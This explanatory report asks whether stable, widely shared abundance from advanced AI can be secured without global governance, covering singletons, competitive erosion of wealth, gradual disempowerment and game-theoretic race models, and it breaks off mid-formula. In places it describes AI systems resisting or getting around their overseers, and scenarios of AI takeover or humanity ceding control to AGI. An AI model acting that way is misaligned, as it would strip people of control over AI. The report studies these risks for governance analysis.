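# Can stable, widely shared abundance from advanced AI be secured without global governance?

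## The goal, and what counts as global governance

Many researchers and developers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make the world far richer. They disagree about whether people can keep that wealth safe, spread it across countries and make it last while states compete as they do now. Some think the states able to build the most powerful systems must first accept common rules. The dispute is hard for outsiders to follow, partly because participants disagree about what counts as a good outcome and what counts as governance.

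Abundance here means output per person so high that everyone could live well without having to work for it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) calculates how large the world economy would have to be for 5% of it to pay every person alive $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, the payments come to about $300 trillion, so the whole economy would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, or roughly $800,000 per person per year. That is 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, depending on how currencies are converted. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate the required six or so doublings would take around two hundred years. The paper cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the economy could double every year, or even every month, after human-level machine intelligence. It assumes such a future in order to study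 it and does not argue that it is likely.

The sum leaves open whether anyone pays out the 5%. A sufficiently rich state, they note, could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, and at that point whether it gives 0.1% or 10% matters much less than whether it gives 0.1% or nothing.

This goal is also different from safety, and the two can conflict. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four ways of handling advanced AI against four risks: loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and the lock-in of a harmful order such as a global dictatorship. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They favour an internationally enforced halt to the most advanced AI work, which they rate as low risk on the first three and middling on lock-in, but they list slow benefits among its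 drawbacks. They expect light regulation, which is close to current practice, to bring fast economic benefits but high risks of misuse and loss of control. None of the four risks covers how widely the gains are shared. These ratings are judgements, and someone who thinks AI is easier to control would rate the options differently.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people. Other definitions are looser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), for example, requires only human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which leaves out bricklaying and much of nursing. The difference matters for abundance because an economy that automated its offices but not its building sites could stall well short of a fiftyfold expansion. Superintelligence is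 AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI, so that each generation of systems helps build the next.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, whoever they are, so an AI that perfectly obeys a dictator is aligned. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. It matters for governance because training a leading system has taken many thousands of advanced chips, which inspectors can find and count more easily than ideas.

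### Five conditions for a good outcome

This report tests every arrangement against the same five conditions. The list combines the risks that Barnett and Scher identify with the longer set of aims that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn drew up. No author has proposed exactly this list.

1. *People keep control of AI.* Control can fail actively, when AI systems resist or get around the people overseeing them, or passively, when people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer steer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure and strong trust in AI among the causes of the passive kind. Picture a world where everyone has a comfortable income and no country threatens another, but AI systems run the ministries and the banks, and no one could take the decisions back.

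2. *There is no major war.* Suppose the United States and China fight over chip factories, kill tens of millions of people and then settle. The survivors build safe AI, share the proceeds and govern themselves well. The other four conditions hold, and hardly anyone would call the whole thing a success.

3. *No small group seizes power irreversibly.* Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or even from the wider elite. One company might then own nearly everything, pay all of humanity a generous stipend, fix its mistakes when people complain, and remain impossible to remove.

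4. *The gains reach people in every country.* In a world that fails here, Americans and Chinese no longer need to work while most Malawians are as poor as before. CIGI's *The Abundance Paradox*, from a Canadian think tank, describes how countries without chips, data and talent could come to depend on foreign AGI for health care and even national security, which would give the suppliers leverage of the kind that oil once gave. Bostrom and colleagues add an argument from fairness. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI bears her share of the risk from superintelligence, so she is owed a share of the benefit.

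5. *The arrangement lasts and can be corrected.* A treaty might deliver everything above for twenty years and then collapse. Or it might hold for ever, with a mistake in its founding rules that no one has the power to amend. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* makes the case for "viatopia", a good position from which to go on choosing, as opposed to a fixed ideal society. Utopianism, as Forethought remarks, has a bad track record.

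The conditions overlap somewhat. People who cannot remove their rulers, or cannot take decisions back from machines, have also lost some of their power to correct things, but the fifth condition concerns the rules and institutions among states. The list has no separate entry for misuse by terrorists, because a world that a small group can wreck with an engineered virus will not last. It also omits two of Bostrom and colleagues' aims. One is the welfare of digital minds, if any are sentient. The other is speed, which matters a lot to people who are old or ill now and might die before the benefits arrive. A reader who cares most about either will want a longer list, and may judge a decades-long halt more harshly.

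### Where global governance begins

The arrangements that people have proposed differ in how far they bind states. From least to most governance, they run as follows.

| Arrangement | What restrains the builders of advanced AI | Global governance? |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Markets and each state's own laws | No |
| Deterrence | Fear that a rival will sabotage or attack a dangerous project | No |
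| Restraint by developers | Companies' own policies and promises to one another | No |
| Limited agreements | States' promises on one narrow matter, such as reporting accidents | Only where checks and penalties back the promise |
| A verified treaty | Common limits on AI, with inspection and penalties | Yes |
| A world authority | A body above states that can make and enforce rules | Yes |

Global governance here means rules that bind the states able to build advanced AI, with some means of checking and enforcing them. Its strongest form is world government, a body with a monopoly on legitimate force over all of humanity.

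Others define global governance differently, and the answer to the main question depends on the definition. Bostrom and colleagues count norms and arrangements from technology firms, investors and charities as governance. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions, both local and global. If a company's safety policy counts, then almost nobody believes that abundance can be secured without governance. If only a world government counts, then even a treaty that lets American and Chinese inspectors into each other's data centres is not global governance, and it is much easier to argue that abundance can be secured without it. A definition between these two preserves the actual disagreement, which is about whether powerful states must accept limits that others can check and enforce.

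The middle line is not always clear. Deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it in time. Barnett and Scher suspect that this may require so much coordination that the result resembles a treaty. They also describe a national project in which the United States reaches superintelligence first, shuts down competing projects and perhaps forces other countries into an American-led regime. That regime would meet the definition of global governance because it would bind states and enforce its rules, even though most of its members never agreed to it. A successful race for dominance is therefore one route to global governance, and people who present it as the alternative are really objecting to governance by consent.

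### From the singleton to three doctrines

The question in its modern form goes back at least to Nick Bostrom's short note *What is a Singleton?* (2006). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its territory such as taxation. World government is only one kind of singleton. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that everyone follows because its followers favour one another and people benefit from joining.

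All kinds of singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up worse off. Bostrom's examples include arms races, extreme inequality after one group gains a decisive technological lead, and competition that pushes life down paths nobody wants. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but not that it would necessarily be a good one. When a single state goes bad, its citizens can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad, but none of this is possible under a bad singleton.

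Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn made this more conditional in a paper whose first version dates from 2016. One of their aims, "conditional stabilization", is that someone takes drastic measures in time if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination. That might require the option to form a singleton, conduct intensive global surveillance, or suppress dangerous knowledge. Because this aim is conditional, a reader can accept it and still think that the drastic measures will never be needed.

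By 2025 the argument had split according to beliefs about the technology itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three groups. Under the *dominance doctrine*, AI takes over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until no one can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to build weapons that defeat every rival's defences, including nuclear deterrents. This is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Adherents of the *extinction doctrine* also expect fast progress and enormously powerful AI, but think no one will be able to control it. On this view, an uncontrolled superintelligence with almost any goal would seek energy and materials, and would sooner or later take those that people need to live. Adherents of the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to take over many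 or most human tasks while states, markets and the balance of power survive in recognisable form. They worry about unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation.

Each doctrine suggests a different view of global governance. If the dominance doctrine is right, somebody will set the world's rules, and the open question is who. If the extinction doctrine is right, one reckless project anywhere is enough to cause extinction, so restraints fail if they leave out any state capable of running one. If the replacement doctrine is right, AI resembles earlier technologies, which countries mostly regulated at home. Progress since 2025 is evidence against the common expectation among this doctrine's adherents that AGI is decades away, but not against the claim that states and markets will survive AGI.

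This sorting simplifies people's views; Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, for example, appears under all three headings. Two of the paper's four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence. The paper ends by urging states to coordinate now, before experts agree on which doctrine is true. It argues that by the time there is enough evidence to settle the question, relations between the powers may be too bad, or AI too advanced, for any agreement. This is a fair argument for preparing early, but a weaker one for accepting burdensome limits early, because on the replacement view those limits would achieve much less.

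### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Writers on all sides tend to run together three claims about global governance.

To call global governance *necessary* is to claim that no good outcome is secure without it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, comes close to this claim in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025). He argues that societies will flourish alongside transformative AI only if they recognise its risks as global and manage it as a global public good. One credible path that met all five conditions without binding rules among states would refute the strong form of the necessity claim, but the path would have to be reliable, because a good outcome reached by luck is not secure.

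Calling global governance *sufficient* means that once it is in place, stable and widely shared abundance will follow. Very few people defend this outright, but anyone who ends an argument at the signing of a treaty assumes it. Bostrom's bad singleton is a counterexample. Barnett and Scher call their own proposed halt an incomplete strategy. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that flourishing will take large investments in people and institutions as well as in the technology.

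The claim that governance is *helpful* is the weakest of the three and the easiest to believe. It means only that binding rules improve the odds. Testing it requires weighing that improvement against the rules' drawbacks, including the chance that someone abuses them.

Whether global governance is feasible is a separate question from whether it is necessary. Chatham House, the London think tank, judged enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China. Washington saw no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and Beijing could not accept outsiders examining confidential models and training methods. If that judgement holds, the world could still need governance that it will not get.

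The answer may also differ between conditions. A single very rich state could meet the fourth without a treaty, by spending a tenth of a percent of its output. Preventing war takes at least two parties, and it is much harder to say whether they need a binding agreement or whether fear of each other would be enough.

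## How competition could erode abundance after AI is made safe

Abundance might not last even if developers learn to build AI that reliably does what its users intend, the great powers stay at peace, and output per person rises fiftyfold. People, firms and states would keep competing, and those that grow fastest would gradually dominate, whether or not anybody likes the way they live. This is the most general reason to think abundance needs global coordination, because it does not depend on rogue AI, wicked rulers or war.

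Nick Bostrom set out an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one scenario, uploads (human minds running as software) find it efficient to hand more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy is still active but no one in it is conscious. In another, minds stay conscious but give up music, jokes and idle conversation, because minds that only work produce more and multiply faster. A country that taxed those minds to protect such pleasures would fall behind its neighbours. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, able to change the terms of competition everywhere at once, could prevent these outcomes.

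Guive Assadi develops the argument much further in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper he wrote at the Center for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He finds more than one way to avoid the problem. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one where competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave every party a little dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

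### Changes that nobody chose

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. The same land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers retreated, died or took up farming themselves. Assadi offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence, which includes genetic studies of early Europe. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

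The shift from foraging to farming is a precedent that counts against expecting wealth to last, because total food production rose while the typical person ate worse. A change nobody chose can still turn out well, since farming societies eventually industrialised and most of their descendants are far better off than any forager was, but that took about ten thousand years.

The first of Assadi's two speculative cases concerns digital minds, which might one day make up most of the world's population and be its main decision-makers. Their owners could easily copy them and modify them to suit their jobs, so these minds could evolve fast. The successful ones might concentrate better, care more about work, enjoy it more, or be more afraid of doing it badly. Joy and fear might raise output equally well, in which case competition alone would not determine which of them these minds felt. In the extreme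 case, Bostrom's unconscious economy, minds might lose conscious experience altogether if it did not help them compete.

The other case is the settlement of space. Settlers who use each new place only to launch more settlers will claim more territory than settlers who stop to enjoy what they have. The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argued that the mix of settlers would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. He also thought that developed settlements would take far fewer resources to defend against invasion than to capture, although long-distance weapons might still destroy them. If defense is that much easier, slower settlers could keep their homes, but they would still lose the unclaimed territory, which is nearly all the territory at the start.

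These examples combine two processes. In the first, a way of life wins and then persists because technology has stopped changing and nothing new disrupts it. In the second, competition changes what decision-makers want. This is harder to reverse because even if people later gained the power to choose, competition would already have shaped what they wanted.

### How population growth uses up wealth

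Income per head is output divided by population, so people can become poor without any fall in production. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's estimate of abundance implied output of about $800,000 per person per year. The poorest people in the world live on roughly $800 a year, or a little over two dollars a day. If output stayed the same while population doubled ten times, average income would shrink by a factor of 1,024, to about that level. Ten times as much output would allow only three or four more doublings before average income fell that low.

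At 1% growth a year, a population takes about 70 years to double, so ten doublings would take about 700 years. Birth rates in rich countries have also fallen far below what would sustain such growth. Hanson expects this fall to be temporary. In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024) he revisits his earlier argument that the present is a "dreamtime", a brief period in which people are rich enough to live by beliefs and values that do not help them multiply. He points to groups such as the Hutterites, a religious community with large families, that are already growing much faster than the societies around them. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that doubled every 25 years, and the rest of the population stayed the same size, the group would make up about half the population after 250 years. The argument is weakest in assuming that the group's descendants would all stay and keep having large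 families, since many may prefer to leave.

Digital minds could greatly shorten the timetable. An owner could copy one as soon as there was hardware to run it, and if their number doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. The new minds would also work, so output would grow too. Incomes would come under pressure once that growth slowed. Assadi argues that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth might then push it down to subsistence.

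Average income could fall close to subsistence while every human being remained rich. This could happen if eight billion people kept their land and shares while trillions of digital workers earned just enough to pay for their electricity. A falling average would therefore undermine widely shared abundance only if people could not hold on to their property, which depends on politics, or if the poverty of the digital workers matters for its own sake, which depends on whether they are conscious.

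In principle, a cap on copying would remove the problem. But a state that imposed one alone would soon have fewer workers, and perhaps fewer soldiers, than a neighbour without one.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle stop this process.

- *World government.* Its monopoly on force would let it ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people do not want. It would have the power to choose, although it might fail to use that power, and it would have to last. Assadi notes that a world government that dissolved after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable.
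- *Strong multilateral coordination.* States could restrain one another with no authority above them. Assadi's model is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, made famous. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the waters into numbered spots and drew lots for a starting place. Each day everyone moved along by one, and the fishers themselves watched for cheating. States managed something similar when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.
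- *Strong defensive advantage.* If protecting oneself is much easier than attacking others, a society can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for millennia because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

World government and strong coordination with checks and penalties are both forms of global governance, but defensive advantage is a fact about technology. So even if Assadi is completely right, global governance is necessary only if defence is too weak to replace it.

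The three conditions also yield a calculation. If the absence of all three makes an evolutionary future inevitable, its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi neither gives nor endorses any estimate. For illustration, suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that no lasting world government forms. If none does, they think it 60% likely that strong coordination fails too, and if both are missing, 50% likely that defence is not strong enough. The bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. If these figures assume that neither human extinction nor an AI takeover comes first, and there is a 20% chance that one of them will, the bound drops to 0.21 × 0.8, or about 0.17.

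These probabilities are conditional. Mistrust that stops states from forming a world government would also make looser agreements harder, so the second figure should be higher than it would be for a world picked at random. The calculation is most useful for showing how much confidence it takes to dismiss the whole idea. Getting the product below 1% requires being 99% sure of a single condition, or nearly 80% sure of each in turn even after the earlier ones have failed, and few people can have good grounds for such confidence.

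The formula's strongest premise is that an evolutionary future is *certain* when all three conditions are missing. Assadi states this in his introduction, but it does not appear in the multiplication. If that future is less than certain, the bound shrinks in proportion. At even odds, 0.21 becomes about 0.1 and 0.17 becomes about 0.08. At one chance in five, 0.17 becomes about 0.03. These are all probabilities of an *unchosen* future, so the chance of a poor or miserable one must be lower still, unless every unchosen future is bad.

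### Why the premise may be too strong

Present-day societies do many things that competition ought to have eliminated. Assadi gives the example of the many countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would help their economies. He also mentions constitutions and religious customs that have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. These practices survive even though there is no world government and multilateral coordination is patchy at best.

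He replies that people today live far above subsistence and can tolerate some inefficiency, which they could not do if population growth caught up with output. He adds that technology changes so quickly that the institutions best suited to one period have no time to spread before the next begins. If progress ever slows, competition will have longer to eliminate the less suited ones.

Both replies are reasonable, but they concern a world in which growth has slowed or stopped. Fast progress in AI would first bring more wealth and more upheaval, and by Assadi's own reasoning, competition would then shape institutions less. Digital minds are the exception, because their makers could copy a successful design in large numbers before its advantages went out of date. Much of the near-term case therefore depends on whether such minds come to run institutions.

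AGI might also make it possible to preserve chosen values, as Assadi recognises. Human values drift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AGI need not age. Error correction could preserve a detailed record of what its makers wanted, and if its goals did change, its operators could restore an earlier copy. This would help keep competition from changing what decision-makers want, but it would do much less to keep one society from displacing another. A society whose AGI perfectly preserves its love of leisure could still lose to one that works harder. The same methods could also preserve a dictator's values, or values that were chosen in good faith but mistaken.

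Patience could also protect uncompetitive values. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, two researchers whom Assadi cites, have suggested that groups with such values could compete hard for as long as they had to, then pursue what they really care about once they were safe from rivals. Competition would then select for willingness to wait rather than for particular ultimate values. This works only if the groups eventually become safe, and only if they are willing to give up much present enjoyment for a distant future.

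Assadi's premise is therefore plausible for a crowded world where technology is mature and defense has no advantage over attack, but doubtful for the first decades of abundance.

### When states and firms no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a nearer danger. It argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work.

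If AI does people's work more cheaply, governments no longer depend on them for it. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on oil or similar income and can buy the loyalty of a few important groups. An automated police force will not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. All this can happen even if every AI system obeys its instructions, because each firm and ministry has sensible reasons to hand over the next task.

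*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the economic side more formally, adding artificial labour to the usual physical capital and human labour. Artificial labour does the work of people, but its owners can accumulate it like machinery and save from its earnings. "Breakaway" is the point where savings from capital and artificial labour cover all the investment needed for further automation. Past that point, automation could continue even if workers had nothing left to save.

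People might then lose out in relative or absolute terms. In *relative disempowerment*, they stay rich through shares or public payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. Abundance survives, but the condition that people keep control of AI fails. In *absolute disempowerment*, which is worse, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even as measured economic output grows rapidly. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose work Kulveit and colleagues build on, add that people might by then be too weak to defend their property rights. This is one way to fill a gap in the population argument, since a fall in average income doesn't by itself mean that humans lose their wealth.

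Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution, the obvious remedy, would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens who live on state payments depend even more on a state that no longer depends on them. Owning capital may not be enough either. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

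International competition makes all this harder to fix. A country could insist on human officials, tax AI heavily or limit what AI systems may own, but each measure would slow its growth somewhat. If only some countries adopt such measures, the countries whose people have the least say may end up with the most powerful economies. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that these limits will succeed only with international coordination, and that even then they will mostly delay the problem.

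That conclusion supports global governance only in part. Coordination would remove the excuse that a rival will otherwise get ahead, but it would not restore a government's need for its citizens, which could disappear even in a country with no rivals. A world government that ran on automated labour would have the same weakness as a national one, and its citizens could not leave for another country.

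Critics also doubt that people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback loops that make matters worse and none that counteract them. He expects resistance, organised movements and perhaps major conflict, quite possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI workers might distort their behaviour less than taxing human workers, who may respond by working less.

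Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and they think elections could continue while the real decisions are made elsewhere. Nobody has observed a state that needs no human labour, so the evidence on both sides comes from analogy. The analogy with rentier states gives mixed evidence. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its people to run the country, so it cannot show whether those institutions would survive in a state that does not. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to reject the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but resistance alone does not secure a good outcome, particularly if it takes the form of the conflict he expects.

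### Whether an evolved future would be bad, and how soon

Hanson accepts much of the forecast but does not share the alarm. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicts that our descendants, biological or artificial, will eventually know that they simply value having more descendants. He qualifies this in a later post, *More On Evolved Values*, where he says that the part of a mind that presents itself to others may still profess nobler aims.

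Hanson's argument also challenges Assadi's first condition. Hanson says that if a world government regulated who could reproduce, selection would favour whoever was best at influencing that government. The government could escape this selection only by stopping nearly all change that affects reproduction. He thinks a civilisation that did so would risk slow decay, and that escaping selection is not worth that risk. Assadi can accept part of this, since he claims only that a world government *could* steer the process, but it raises the standard that such a government must meet. A government that merely existed, or that regulated births and copying in the ordinary way, would change what competitors competed for without ending the competition.

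On values, Hanson argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that future AIs will be our descendants rather than rival aliens, and that it is a mistake to fear or fight them for being different. This is a serious answer to people who object only that the future will be unfamiliar. It does not answer objections to a future in which workers live in fear or no conscious beings exist.

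Hanson expects distant descendants to live closer to subsistence than people do now. He disagrees with the pessimists about how bad that would be and whether preventing it would require too great a sacrifice. Someone who wants wealth to last for everyone can agree with him about the value of strange successors and still want to prevent that outcome.

Assadi takes a position between the two. Unplanned competition produced many good things in the present world, so fitness and goodness overlap, but it would be odd if they coincided exactly. If the best possible future is vastly better than an ordinary good one, most of the possible value could be lost even in a fairly pleasant evolutionary future. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, calls this kind of loss *value erosion*. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

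Timing may matter more for policy than any of this. Farming spread over thousands of years, and settling space would take far longer. At the other extreme, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AGI and dies out as a result, with most of that risk coming from a handover between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgement, and it concerns the rapid automation of industry rather than slow selection among minds or cultures. Assadi distinguishes the claim that an evolutionary future is reasonably likely from a forecast of imminent catastrophe.

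If competition erodes abundance slowly, states could wait and coordinate later with better information and tools. Waiting is risky if competition changes the decision-makers first, because they may no longer want to stop it. Acting early also has risks. Assadi warns that pushing for world government could lead to global tyranny, and suggests that multilateral coordination may be more promising. He also points out that people who believe competition overrides human choices should doubt their own power to prevent the result. The long-run argument about competition is therefore a better reason to keep coordination possible than to set up a world authority soon. For example, a limit on the mass copying of digital minds would be much easier to agree on before any state's economy depended on them.

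## When rival states will race and when they will hold back

A race to superintelligence may not leave states time to coordinate later, as slow competition among cultures and digital minds does. Two rival states might each cut corners on safety for fear of coming second, and both might end up worse off than if both had slowed down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to win this race. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher. Whether he is right depends largely on how dangerous racing is and how dangerous leaders believe it is.

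### One race, three games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two equally capable states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. Winning the race safely is worth 10 and losing it is worth −5. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, is worth −100 to both, whoever causes it. If both hold back, each gets 2 from slower progress. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. These numbers are illustrative.

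Let p be the chance of catastrophe when both states race, and r the chance when only one does. A lone racer has nobody at its heels and can take more care, so r is smaller than p. A state can then expect:

- 2 if both hold back
- 10(1 − r) − 100r if it races alone
- −5(1 − r) − 100r if it holds back while its rival races
- 2.5(1 − p) − 100p if both race, since 2.5 is the average of 10 and −5

| State's choice | Rival's choice | p = 10%, r = 5% | p = 12%, r = 10% | p = 25%, r = 10% |
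|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Race | Hold back | 4.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Hold back | Race | −9.75 | −14.5 | −14.5 |
| Race | Race | −7.75 | −9.8 | −23.1 |
| **Best choice** | | Race regardless | Do what the rival does | Hold back regardless |

With p at 10% and r at 5%, the states are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4.5 against 2) or races (−7.75 against −9.75). Both therefore race and get −7.75, although each would get 2 if both held back. Promises don't help, because a state that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

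With p at 12% and r at 10%, the rival states are in a *trust dilemma*, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. A state that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to do the same, but one that expects its rival to race would rather race too than be left behind. Holding back leaves a state 3 points better off than racing would if its rival also holds back, and 4.7 points worse off if its rival races. A state should therefore prefer to hold back if it is at least 61% sure that its rival will.

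When p is 25%, a state does better to stay out of the race even if it is certain that its rival is racing. It expects to lose by staying out, but joining would more than double the chance of catastrophe.

With these payoffs, a state no longer gains by racing against a restrained rival once r passes about 7.3%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives a similar threshold from a simpler model in which mutual restraint has a payoff of zero. The risk that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of a rival's victory cannot create a prisoner's dilemma by itself.

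Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask instead how much a country gains from speed. In their model, written for the research organisation RAND, the first country to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either of them hurried. A careful country facing a hurried one still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

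(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If a careful country would still win 40% of the time, hurrying raises its chances by only ten percentage points, and a fairly small shared loss is enough to make restraint stable. Root (2026) also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that catastrophic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

The need for global governance depends on which game states are playing. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, self-interested states will race unless something changes their payoffs, which is a strong argument for rules with penalties. In a trust dilemma, good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough to persuade a state to do the same. Where restraint is a state's best choice whatever its rival does, states only need to understand the danger.

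The example also implies that partly successful safety research could leave both states worse off. Suppose researchers cut p from 12% to 10% and r from 10% to 5%. Every way of racing is now safer, but the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that trusted each other and got 2 each will now race and get −7.75 each. A big enough improvement would remove the problem, since a race with no risk would give each state 2.5.

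### A race that defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. The argument rests on two assumptions that an advocate of racing must already accept. The first is the dominance doctrine's premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, which requires a leap in military power too sudden for other states to match. The second is that states are rational, understand this prospect and care above all about their own survival. The paper defends neither assumption, but argues that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be disastrous for the racers.

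Racing to build superintelligence could start a war, because a rival that saw a decisive advantage coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The racing state could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no one to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the contest would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

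The same assumptions make loss of control both worse and more likely. It would be worse because the system could overpower every army. The system would also have to improve extremely fast to outrun all its rivals, leaving its makers little time to find methods of control that still worked.

If a state survived all this, the few people who controlled its superintelligence would also have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup far easier. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

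If these dangers are real, each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and will race only because it expects the other to. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, so it builds. Good evidence that China was holding back would reverse the decision.

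They add that this evidence can be far from perfect, because the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less sure a state must be that its rival is complying. This is only partly right, because the confidence a state needs also depends on what it suffers if it holds back and the rival cheats. Suppose that in the trust dilemma above losing were as bad as catastrophe, as it might be for a state that cares only about survival. A mutual race would then be worth −51.6 instead of −9.8, so restraint would look far better. Yet the confidence required would rise from 61% to 94%, because a deceived state would lose everything. The required confidence would fall again if racing unopposed were very dangerous, which Katzke and Futerman also believe, and their optimism about imperfect checks depends heavily on that belief.

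### What a lead changes

In real races one side is usually ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between a leading state and a trailing one, and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in both states' interests. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

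The model has four main variables. The first is the capability gap between the states. The second, C, is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of a safe win. The third, W, is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all. The paper describes the fourth, σ, as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in its formulas, so σ actually measures how much luck determines who wins.

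The model gives a state that wins by racing a 15% chance of causing catastrophe, and one that wins while pausing no chance at all. A pausing state still moves towards superintelligence, only more slowly and carefully, so the "moratorium" is not a permanent ban. Let L be the chance that a state would lose if both made the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ, the boost from racing. A state then prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

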